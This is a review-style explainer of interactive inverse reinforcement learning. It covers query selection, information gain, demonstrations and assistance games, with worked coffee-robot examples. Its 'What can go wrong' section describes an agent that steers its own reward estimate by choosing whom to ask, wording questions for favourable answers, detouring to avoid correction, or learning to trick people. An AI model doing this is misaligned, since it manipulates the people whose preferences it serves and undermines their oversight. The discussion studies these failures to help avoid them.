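# Interactive inverse reinforcement learning: asking people about their preferences without distorting the answers

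## What does a robot do when it asks a person about a reward function?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what that person does or says. The program's output is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or course of behaviour, with higher numbers for those the person wants more. In interactive IRL, the program's own questions or actions affect the evidence it receives. IRL matters to robotics and AI safety because people are bad at writing reward functions by hand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot can score highest by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

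A small household task illustrates the basic terms. A robot carries a cup of coffee from the kitchen counter to a person at a desk. The short route takes four steps, and on one of them the cup passes over an open laptop. The long route takes seven steps and avoids the laptop. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions of the robot, the cup and the laptop. An *action* is anything the robot can do in that state, such as rolling forward one step or asking the person a question. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the robot does in each situation, and a *trajectory* is one run through the task, here one of the two routes. The *history* is the full sequence of the robot's actions and observations up to some point, including its questions and the person's replies.

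Suppose the person values a delivered coffee at 10 points and subtracts 1 point for each step. A "quick" reward function with only these terms gives the short route 6 points and the long route 3. A "careful" reward function also subtracts 8 points for carrying the cup over the laptop, so the short route scores −2 and the long route still scores 3. The robot does not know which function describes the person.

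### Learning by watching

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the program searches for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a person's behaviour and searches for the reward function. Stuart Russell proposed the problem in 1998. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, he and Andrew Ng worked out which reward functions are compatible with a given policy, assuming the person behaves optimally. The learner in this classical version is passive. It watches the person fetch coffee on many mornings and cannot choose what it sees.

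Ng and Russell's condition is short. Let R be a list of rewards, one for each state, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the person follows policy π, P_a the same table when the person takes action a everywhere, and I the identity matrix. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

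(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state onward by following π. The inequality therefore requires that no departure from π, even for a single step, leads to better states on average. Every R that satisfies the inequality explains the behaviour, and usually a great many do. Setting R to zero everywhere always satisfies it, because every action is then equally good.

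Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three sources of this ambiguity. The first is the constant reward function just mentioned, which no amount of observation can rule out. The second is the choice of units: rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard both as problems of representation, and they are right that these matter little. The third source, which does matter, is the situation in which the learner observes the person. If the laptop stays in a drawer, a quick person and a careful person both take the short route every time, and the robot can't tell them apart however long it watches.

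More data of the same kind does not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward function stays unidentifiable even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the learner often does not need a unique answer. A robot that will only work in a room without laptops can treat quick and careful as the same thing, because both lead to the same route. The ambiguity causes problems when the robot uses its estimate in a new situation, such as one where there is a laptop in the room.

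A different situation or a different kind of evidence does help. Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments in which it observes the person. They prove that if the learner can set up any environment on a fixed set of states and actions, it needs only a small (logarithmic) number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as is possible in principle. In the kitchen, one experiment would be enough, because the robot could leave the laptop on the direct route and see which way the person walks. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the related point that combining types of data can help, since one type may settle what another leaves open.

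Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also object to having the robot only watch. A person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot looks on teaches it poorly. A better teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Classical IRL does not model these interactions, because it assumes that the person is just doing the task.

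### One question and one answer

So the robot shows the person both routes on a screen, with the laptop in place, and asks which one to take. A *query* is anything a robot presents to a person for a response. Callaghan (2024) lists four common types: demonstrations, in which the person performs the task; corrections to something the robot has done; preferences between options; and binary critiques, which mark behaviour as good or bad.

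Before the question the robot gives each reward function a probability of 50%. To learn from the reply it also needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person with a given reward function would answer. Say that a careful person picks the long route 90% of the time and a quick person picks it 10% of the time, by a slip or on a whim. The person picks the long route. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed answer, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

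P(careful | long route) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

The robot's *posterior*, its probabilities over reward functions after taking the evidence into account, is now 90% careful and 10% quick. If the robot asks again on another day and gets the same reply, the probability of careful rises to about 98.8%. If it gets the opposite reply, that probability falls back to 50%. Both figures assume that the second answer is new evidence, but a person who repeats the first answer just to be consistent gives the robot no new information. If the robot's model of the person leaves this out, the robot will become overconfident.

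The calculation used three things that every method in this field has in some form: a set of candidate reward functions, a human model, and a rule for choosing queries. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses all three in a grid of squares, some of which are mud, water or lava. The robot does not know how bad each type of ground is for the person, so the candidates are the possible rewards for the three types, with a prior probability over them. The human model is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that the expert chooses better actions more often than worse ones but does not always choose the best. Each query is a starting square, from which the expert demonstrates a whole trajectory. The robot scores every possible starting square by how much it expects to learn from a demonstration there, requests one from the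 highest-scoring square, and updates its posterior. It repeats this until it reaches its limit on demonstrations.

Any of these parts can be wrong without the error showing up in the arithmetic. If the person at the desk cares about noise and neither candidate accounts for it, the robot will still become confident in one of them. Callaghan compared three structures for the reward function and found that an agent typically learns best when its structure matches the teacher's. The human model matters even more, because it turns a reply into evidence. If a careful person had picked the long route only 60% of the time, and a quick person 40%, the same answer would have justified a posterior of 60%.

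### What people mean by interactive IRL

"Interactive inverse reinforcement learning" and similar names refer to different problems. One is how a robot should question a person, as in the coffee query. Bajgar and colleagues call this active IRL and trace it to work by Lopes and others in 2009. The person responds, the robot updates its estimate of the reward function, and it can wait until the questions are over to start its actual task.

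A second use of the name covers learning while acting with a person. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, describe a maze in which a human walks towards a target and the learner, who does not know where the target is, unlocks doors. The learner asks no questions, but its choice of doors determines which paths the human can take, and so what the human's path can reveal about the target. The two share a goal, as in the *assistance game* of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where both share the human's reward function but only the human knows it. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, use the name more widely, to also include a defender who infers a cyberattacker's goal, and a car and a pedestrian who cross the same junction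 with different destinations.

*Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 workshop paper by Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike, uses the term in a third sense. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, summarises it as a study of the incentives of an agent that learns about a reward function while maximising the reward. This use differs from the other two in what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent that asks its questions first and acts later, with no stake in the outcome, has no reason to prefer one reply over another. If the agent also collects reward according to whatever it learns, some replies earn it more reward than others. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) write in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that when learning and maximising happen together, the person's feedback becomes a target for optimisation.

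A household robot that stays in service for years would probably do all of this at once. All of it differs from *interactive reinforcement learning*, a neighbouring field that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) review in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. In that field, a person adjusts some part of a program as it learns, for instance by advising an action or pointing it towards a promising object, and the program need not infer anything about what the person wants.

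### What can go wrong

After the reply "long route" and with a posterior of 90%, the robot can still be badly mistaken for three different reasons.

The answer may be distorted, meaning that what the person says has changed but what they want has not. Suppose the robot labels the long route "safe" on its screen, and the label leads quick and careful people alike to choose it 90% of the time. The reply then carries no information, so the correct posterior is still 50%. The robot arrives at 90% because its human model omits the label's effect. This mismatch between the human model and how the person really behaves is called *misspecification*, and here the robot's own wording caused it.

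The question may instead have changed the person's preference. The person had never thought about coffee and laptops until the robot asked, and now minds about it. The reply is sincere, and the posterior may be about right for the person after the question, but it is wrong for the person before it. Which of the two the robot ought to serve is an open question. Most methods cannot represent this change because they assume that one fixed reward function underlies all the evidence. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that even the earlier work that models humans as uncertain or error-prone assumes the person's policy is fixed over time.

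Finally, the agent may steer its own estimate of the reward function. Suppose two people live in the house, one quick and one careful, and the robot is designed so that either one's answer settles which reward function it will maximise. The best delivery scores 6 under the quick resident's function and 3 under the careful resident's. A robot that can foresee both answers does better by its own measure if it asks the quick resident. Both residents would answer honestly and neither would change their mind, so the fault lies in how the robot chose its evidence. An agent can also steer by not asking, as in an example on Arbital where a delivery robot detours around its user to avoid being corrected.

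These failures need different repairs. Neutral wording or a better human model can deal with a distorted answer, but neither settles whether the earlier or the later self's preferences count after a change. Nor will they stop an agent from seeking the answer it gains from, and a more accurate human model could even help such an agent predict whom to ask. The failures also occur together. A robot that words its question to get the reply it gains from both distorts the answer and steers its own estimate. Armstrong and colleagues point out that people have biases which an agent may exploit, "even accidentally", and that such an agent could have an interest in learning to trick people.

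## How does the robot choose its next question?

The coffee robot had only one question to ask, but a robot arm with seven joints can carry a cup in so many ways that it could ask a person to compare hundreds of thousands of pairs of movements. The person will answer perhaps twenty. *Active learning* is the branch of machine learning where the program chooses its own training data. When it is used to learn reward functions, most of the effort goes into finding a good score for ranking the possible questions.

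### One round of questioning

Most of the methods below model the person's reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, such as how near the cup came to the laptop and how long the trip took. The reward for a trajectory ξ is R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values and ω is the list of weights. The designer supplies the features, so the robot only has to learn ω.

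Each round starts from the robot's current posterior over the weights ω. The robot cannot store a probability for every possible set of weights, so it draws a large sample in which the sets that fit the earlier answers appear most often. It then needs candidate queries. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) prepared 500,000 random queries in advance, and the robot went through the whole list every round. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) instead constructs queries in a continuous space, such as a space of colours when the program is looking for a user's favourite shade of blue.

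For each candidate question, the robot uses its human model to predict how likely each reply would be under each sampled ω. A formula turns these predictions into a score. The robot asks the question with the highest score, updates its posterior and repeats the process. This procedure is *greedy*, meaning it looks only one question ahead. Planning the best whole sequence of questions is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

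### Volume removal

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had a robot show people two trajectories and ask which was better. They scored these queries by a quantity called *volume removal*. They chose comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate or numerically rate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of a many-jointed arm.

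Think of the robot's belief as one unit of probability spread over the candidate reward functions. When a reply q to the query Q comes in, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's share by P(q | Q, ω), the reply's probability for a person with weights ω. Before the rescaling, the shares add up to less than one, and the missing part is the volume removed. It equals 1 − P(q | Q), where P(q | Q) is the probability of the reply averaged over the robot's current beliefs. The robot does not know the reply in advance, so it averages over the possible replies:

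V(Q) = Σ_q P(q | Q) · [1 − P(q | Q)] = 1 − Σ_q P(q | Q)².

With two options, V is highest, at 0.5, when the robot considers both replies equally likely. This seems sensible, since a robot learns little from a question whose answer it can predict. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of rounds the method needs, and in a driving simulation it learned faster than methods that did not actively choose their queries.

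Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in the score. Suppose the robot shows the person the same trajectory twice. The person can only guess, so each reply has a probability of one half and V is 0.5, the highest possible value, even though the answer teaches the robot nothing. Bıyık and colleagues point out that volume removal works in practice because the search for the highest-scoring question usually gets stuck on another question before it reaches this one.

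Volume removal produces questions with two nearly identical options more often than questions with two identical ones. For example, if a household robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely, volume removal splits the range in half. The robot then asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference nobody can see.

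### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed *information gain* as a replacement. It rests on entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The information gain of a query is the amount by which the robot expects the reply to reduce its uncertainty about ω. There are two equivalent ways to write it:

I(ω; q | Q) = H(ω) − E_q[H(ω | q, Q)] = H(q | Q) − E_ω[H(q | ω, Q)].

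E_q is an average over possible replies, and E_ω is an average over candidate reward functions. In the second version, H(q | Q) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The term after the minus sign is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the reply would be even to someone who knew the person's reward function. Volume removal has no corresponding term.

In the coffee query, the robot considers the long and short routes equally likely answers before the reply, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Careful and quick people each give their usual answer 90% of the time, so the answer would have an entropy of only 0.47 bits if the robot knew which type of person it was asking. The information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The robot's uncertainty about the person's type falls by the same amount, because either reply takes it from an even split to 90%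 confidence.

| The robot shows | "First" if careful | "First" if quick | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the long route and the short route | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| two routes that pass the laptop at nearly the same distance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.03 bits |
| the long route twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

Volume removal scores all three questions equally. Information gain scores the coffee question far higher because the person can answer it with some confidence, and a hesitant answer is poor evidence of their preferences. A robot that maximises information gain therefore tends to ask easier questions, without any separate rule about ease.

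However, the robot uses a model of the human to estimate how easy a question is. This is usually the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of choosing a trajectory ξ is proportional to exp(R(ξ)). Under that model, a choice is easy whenever one option has a much higher reward than the other. But a person may still find it hard to compare two movements with very different rewards if they differ in speed, height, angle and distance all at once. If the human model is wrong, the robot's estimate of how much information the answer will provide is wrong too.

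Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal", and add a parameter δ for the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. They set δ = 1, so when the two options are identical, the model gives "about equal" a probability of 46% and each of the other replies 27%. Because the replies are no longer equally likely, showing the same trajectory twice is no longer the best query, even under volume removal. In simulations the "about equal" button helped volume removal a lot, but information gain still learned faster.

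### Whether people notice

In their 2021 article, Bıyık and colleagues tested the two scores on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real Fetch robot arm. In each task, a participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen with each score, without knowing which score was used for which question. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

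Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also saw fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot. At the end of those two tasks, they watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward function and on average said the one from information gain matched their preferences better (p < 0.05). This last measure is the most useful because it compares what the robot learned with what people say they want, rather than with a target set by the experimenters.

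The study does not show that the questions left the person's preferences unchanged. Before the first query, the experimenters asked participants to rank the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. The ranking probably reduced noise, but it may also have led people to form a preference and stick to it, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the ranking.

A more recent user study, in *CRED* (2026), collected only six comparisons for each of two tasks, one tabletop and one navigation. It measured ease, mental workload and the correlation between the learned reward and a ground-truth reward. Participants found CRED's questions easier to evaluate and less demanding. The study again measured whether people can answer the questions, but not whether asking differently would have changed their answers.

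### When to stop

Every question takes up someone's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(Q) from the information gain and have the robot stop when even the best remaining query has a negative net value. The cost can represent the time an answer takes or how hard the query is to interpret. One version in the 2021 article assigns a lower cost to a query when its two trajectories differ mainly in a single feature, which partly addresses the many-features problem above. The designer still has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of someone's time.

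They argue that this rule is optimal because information has diminishing returns. On average, a later question adds no more information than it would if the robot asked it now, and so no more than the best question available now. If that best question adds too little to be worth asking, a series of questions isn't worth asking either.

The proof compares stopping with asking a fixed number of further questions, but a robot that can decide after each reply may do better. Suppose the coffee robot is already 90% sure that the person is careful, and each question carries a penalty of 0.22 bits. Asking about the routes again would gain 0.21 bits on average, so under the rule the robot stops. But the person has an 18% chance of picking the short route this time, which would return the robot to an even split, where the same question would gain 0.53 bits on average. A robot that asks once more, and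 then asks again only after such a surprise, gains about 0.31 bits on average for an average penalty of 0.26. Stopping early therefore loses only about 0.05 bits here, but for a robot that adapts to the answers, the rule is a good approximation and not optimal.

The 2019 paper claimed that greedily choosing questions by information gain comes provably close to the best possible sequence of questions. The 2021 article says that no such guarantee holds, because the diminishing returns do not extend to the case where each question depends on earlier replies. It adds that the guarantee for volume removal holds but is not very informative about learning, since it concerns the volume before rescaling. The case for information gain therefore rests on the experiments.

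Those experiments mostly cover the early questions. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes what happens later. The information-gain objective favors trajectories between which the current estimate of ω predicts no clear preference. Once that estimate is nearly right, the person has little preference between them either. After teaching a robot for half an hour, they then see options that have little to do with what they asked for. The 2021 article mentions a related finding by Habibian and colleagues, that such questions may lead people to conclude that the robot has not learned what it in fact has. Other scores are available. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes one based on regret, the reward lost by acting on a wrong estimate.

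### Other things to ask for

A comparison between two trajectories gives the robot at most one bit of information. A demonstration usually provides much more, though the information is less precise. Bıyık and colleagues combine the two in DemPref, which collects demonstrations before asking for comparisons. They prove that this order is at least as informative as the reverse, because the robot can choose better questions after seeing a demonstration, and a demonstration it has no part in choosing is equally useful whenever it comes.

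In simulation, a single demonstration replaced many questions. Without one, the robot needed 30 comparisons in the driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 with the Fetch arm to match the accuracy it reached with one demonstration and 10 comparisons. More demonstrations did not always help. With the Fetch arm, the robot learned more slowly from three than from one, because good demonstrations are hard to give with that arm and poor ones made the robot confident in the wrong weights.

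Fifteen participants then trained a real Fetch arm to reach a target while avoiding a block. Each used two systems: ordinary Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref for future use (p < 0.05 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard, and some of the IRL robots had learned to weight the obstacle so heavily that they did not attempt to reach the target. Yet participants did not find DemPref easier to use, perhaps because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question. This version still used volume removal, and one participant complained that it was hard to tell what the questions were about.

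In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), the robot proposes one trajectory and the person divides it into good and bad stretches. This suits a trajectory that starts well and ends badly, because a comparison of whole trajectories wouldn't show which part was bad. The robot estimates how much its beliefs would change if the person marked a given action as good or as bad, and weights the two estimates by the probability of each answer. This is another form of information gain. The robot considers only trajectories that would be optimal under some sampled reward function, since a path built action by action might wander back and forth in a way nobody could judge.

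In small grid worlds, marking up an eight-step path took two cuts on average and gave the robot eight labels. Cui and Niekum compared this with an older method in which the robot asks for the right action at separately chosen squares. The robot learned more per round from the older method at first, because knowing the right action is more informative than knowing that some action was wrong. Marking up paths did better per unit of effort, assuming one cut takes the person as much effort as one demonstrated action. The result depends heavily on that assumption, which the experiments could not check because they used a simulated expert.

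People can also choose between reward functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she rewards only low prices. When the assistant picks a flight with a stopover, she adds a penalty for stops, and she is satisfied when it then picks the right flight. Because overnight flights never came up in her tests, she forgets to penalize them, and the assistant later buys one.

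The remedy is to offer Alice a small set of *proxy* reward functions, which stand in for what she really wants, and ask which gives the best behaviour in the test she can see. The robot might offer two that both ignore stopovers but differ on price and overnight travel. With one, the robot would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight Alice wants most, but her choice of the $8 one shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Pairwise choices like this can reveal her whole ranking of behaviours, whereas picking the best reward function from a long list would reveal only her favourite.

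Mindermann and colleagues also let the person set the weight of one or a few features, as if with a slider, while the robot fixes the others at informative values. They tested both kinds of query on simulated flight shopping and a grid world, with 20 queries per run, and measured how much reward the robot lost in new environments. After about five queries, small random sets did better than repeated choices from the full list of 10,000 reward functions, although a large set taught the robot more on the first query. Choosing the sets by information gain improved the results further. These results are a best case because no people took part, and the simulated Alice followed exactly the human model that the robot used to interpret her, down to the error rate.

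### Choosing the kind of question

A robot could also decide each time whether to ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a simple yes or no, but it needs a common measure to choose between them. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) treats every reply as dividing trajectories into an accepted set and a rejected set. A demonstration accepts one trajectory and rejects all the others the person could have shown. A correction accepts the person's modified version and rejects the robot's original. The probability of a reply is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of the accepted trajectories, divided by the same sum over both sets. The robot can then calculate information gain in the same way for every kind of query.

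When it treated all queries as equally burdensome, INQUIRE usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, much like DemPref. In a task where it had to estimate eight numbers directly and could not ask for demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before turning to comparisons. INQUIRE did particularly well when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position, where a second demonstration is likely to repeat the first.

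Fitzgerald and colleagues then set costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no judgement, and INQUIRE asked for more yes-or-no judgements. The method divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration that costs four times as much as a yes-or-no judgement needs to be only about 1.9 times as informative. The four costs are illustrative, and the teacher was a program that always gave its best answer. Real people make mistakes, and those mistakes differ by type of query. A demonstration with a mistake in it may still be roughly right, whereas a mistaken yes-or-no judgement gives the robot the opposite of what the person meant.

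### Telling the person what to look at

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) begins with a robot that has already watched some demonstrations. A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup far from the laptop but ignore how close it comes to someone at the table. The usual method turns these demonstrations into a posterior that is wrong about how much distance from people matters, and the robot uses its first questions to correct the error.

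Merker and colleagues sort the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they neglected and those that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to an apple. They detect neglected features from the variance in the demonstrations, using their earlier method, and ask a language model ten times whether each feature is irrelevant. The robot summarises its posterior as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, and keeps what it learned about the well-taught features. For the neglected features, it sets the precision to zero, which makes the distribution flat. It pulls the weights of the irrelevant features towards zero, more strongly the more the language model's answers agree. With this *informed prior*, almost all of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so choosing questions by ordinary information gain leads to trajectories that differ in those features.

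The robot can also add an explanation to each query. It says that it is unsure how to handle, say, the distance to the laptop, and asks the person to focus on that. The human model changes accordingly. Each feature l gets an attention value β_l, and the probability that the person picks trajectory A over B becomes

P(A) = exp(Σ_l β_l ω_l Φ_l(A)) / [exp(Σ_l β_l ω_l Φ_l(A)) + exp(Σ_l β_l ω_l Φ_l(B))].

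After an explanation, β_l is zero for every feature the robot did not mention, so the robot assumes that the person ignored those features completely.

The simulations used two tabletop scenes, one with a stove and one with coffee. In each scene, the demonstrations neglected one or two of the four relevant features, in every possible combination, for a total of 20 cases. The robot was scored on the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set. On average, the informed prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The gain of "up to 30.8%" in the abstract is the largest gap, which occurred after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction in which the utensil pointed. Pulling only the irrelevant weights towards zero helped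 less, so much of the benefit seems to come from discarding what the demonstrations had wrongly suggested.

Explanations were less reliable in simulation. With one neglected feature, they helped for the first few questions and then made the results worse. The robot kept learning about one feature from the answers but learned nothing about how to balance it against the others.

In the user study, twelve participants each tried all four combinations of standard or informed prior, with and without explanations. In each combination, they answered ten comparisons for a task with the laptop neglected and ten for one with the person neglected. The informed prior and the explanations each brought the robot closer to the true reward (p < 0.001 for both), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their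 purpose clearer, and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants did not feel significantly better able to express what mattered, and they showed no significant preference for explanations in their final rankings.

Merker and colleagues compared these workload ratings with those of twelve people in an earlier study who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was far lower for comparisons (3.8 against 31.7), but overall workload did not differ significantly. The researchers also ran some of the trajectories on a real arm carrying a knife, after simulated rather than live questioning. When the demonstrations had neglected a cat on the counter, the standard method still moved the knife noticeably closer to the cat after ten questions than the informed prior did.

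The participants taught the robot assigned preferences rather than their own. The experimenters told them the four objectives, including staying away from the laptop, and showed them three good trajectories before each set of questions. Every session also started from the same simulated demonstrations, and the robot was given the correct list of neglected features. So the study measures how well the robot recovers an assigned reward function under favourable conditions. Drawing attention to the laptop could do little harm, because the participants had already been told that it mattered.

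At home, someone who hardly cares about the laptop might give it more weight because the robot has just mentioned it, and the robot would record this as a preference. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. To find out whether the explanation changes the answer, researchers would have to show people with their own preferences the same two trajectories, with and without the explanation, and compare the replies. None of the user studies above did this. The gain from explanations in Merker and colleagues' study doesn't show whether people's answers changed, because the method also changes how the robot interprets replies after giving an explanation.

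## What can a robot learn by acting alongside the person?

A robot that shares a kitchen with someone can learn without asking questions, because the person keeps responding to what it does. Suppose the person carries the coffee today while the robot pushes a trolley. If the trolley blocks the long route, quick and careful people alike have to take the cup over the laptop, so the robot learns nothing by watching. If the trolley leaves both routes clear, the person can choose. With the same human model as before, seeing them take the long route raises the probability of "careful" from 50% to 90%, just as their answer did. But the trolley's position also affects how soon the coffee arrives, so the robot has to weigh how much it would learn against how much it would help.

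### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this situation as a game between a human and a robot. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after both have acted, and a set of possible reward parameters θ, which play the same role as the weights ω in a preference query. The reward at each step is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's.

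The game starts with a first state and a value of θ drawn from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act at the same time, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so it can learn about θ only from what the human does. A solution is a pair of policies with the highest expected total discounted reward.

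Because the players share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without the designer adding a bonus for either. A robot that simply copied a person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself in the morning, whereas the robot in the game is rewarded only when the human gets coffee. The definition assumes that the human knows θ from the start and that θ never changes, so it leaves out people who are still finding out what they like.

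Games in which two players hold different private information are usually very hard to solve, with a worst-case running time that grows doubly exponentially. This one is easier because θ is the only private information. One can imagine a coordinator who does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a list of what to do for each possible θ. The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that cannot see the whole state. Its state is the pair (s, θ), so a kitchen with 100 states and two candidate reward functions becomes a POMDP with 200 states. The robot can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its posterior over θ.

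The game is still hard, because the coordinator has to choose among whole lists of instructions and POMDPs are difficult even with few actions. A designer also cannot program the human to follow the coordinator's plan, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

### Teaching and performing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if no robot were watching is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects the person to act that way. In their example, a human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and then a robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The robot starts out believing that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

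If θ = 0.49, a human acting on her own would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. A robot that expects her to act this way concludes that θ is below 0.5. It will get no more information, so its best plan is to act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have concluded that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on the items she made herself and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

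By the same arithmetic, making one of each gives a total of 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples gives 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, about 0.45, and by symmetry better than two of the other item when θ is below 51/92, about 0.55. A teacher does best to make one of each anywhere between those values, whereas someone acting alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

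Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated navigation task. The expert demonstrator went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. An instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to visit the other good area too. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the instructive demonstrations (p < 0.0001). However, the demonstrator was a program that planned its path using the robot's exact learning algorithm, whereas a real person would have to guess how the robot learns.

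### The robot's policy as an environment

Kleine Büning and colleagues make the robot responsible for producing informative behaviour. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy π₁ and shows it to the human, who replies with a policy π₂. Since the human knows what the robot will do in every state, the robot becomes part of the surroundings. The probability that the human's action b leads from state s to state s′ is

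P_π₁(s′ | s, b) = Σ_a π₁(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

an average over the actions a that the robot might take. The human now has an ordinary single-agent problem to solve, and the solution is a demonstration in an environment that the robot has shaped. Ng and Russell's inequality for optimal behaviour applies to each demonstration, with P_π₁ as the transition probabilities. Every episode adds a batch of inequalities, and the robot keeps only the reward functions that satisfy them all.

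A response rules out a reward function only if someone with that reward function would have done something else. In a maze, two people might both walk through an open door to the east, even if one has a target in the north-east and the other in the south-east. If the robot instead opens the doors to the north and south, the first person goes north and the second goes south, which reveals the difference between their targets. A robot that keeps opening the east door gets the same inequalities on the reward function each time.

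Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that one well-chosen environment can be enough to identify a person's reward function. For any reward function, there are transition probabilities under which the optimal response fits only that function and versions of it that differ in scale or by a constant. The theorem assumes that the human acts optimally and that the robot can create any transition probabilities, which a robot with only a few doors to control can't do. The right environment also depends on the reward function, which the robot doesn't know. The robot can use an episode to check a guess, but the theorem doesn't specify which guess to check.

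Their practical algorithm picks a reward function that fits all the responses so far, using a random criterion to choose among the candidates, and commits to the best policy for it. It doesn't look for the most informative environment, but the human's response may still contradict a wrong guess. The average regret shrinks to zero, assuming that responses can contradict every guess that leads to a worse joint policy.

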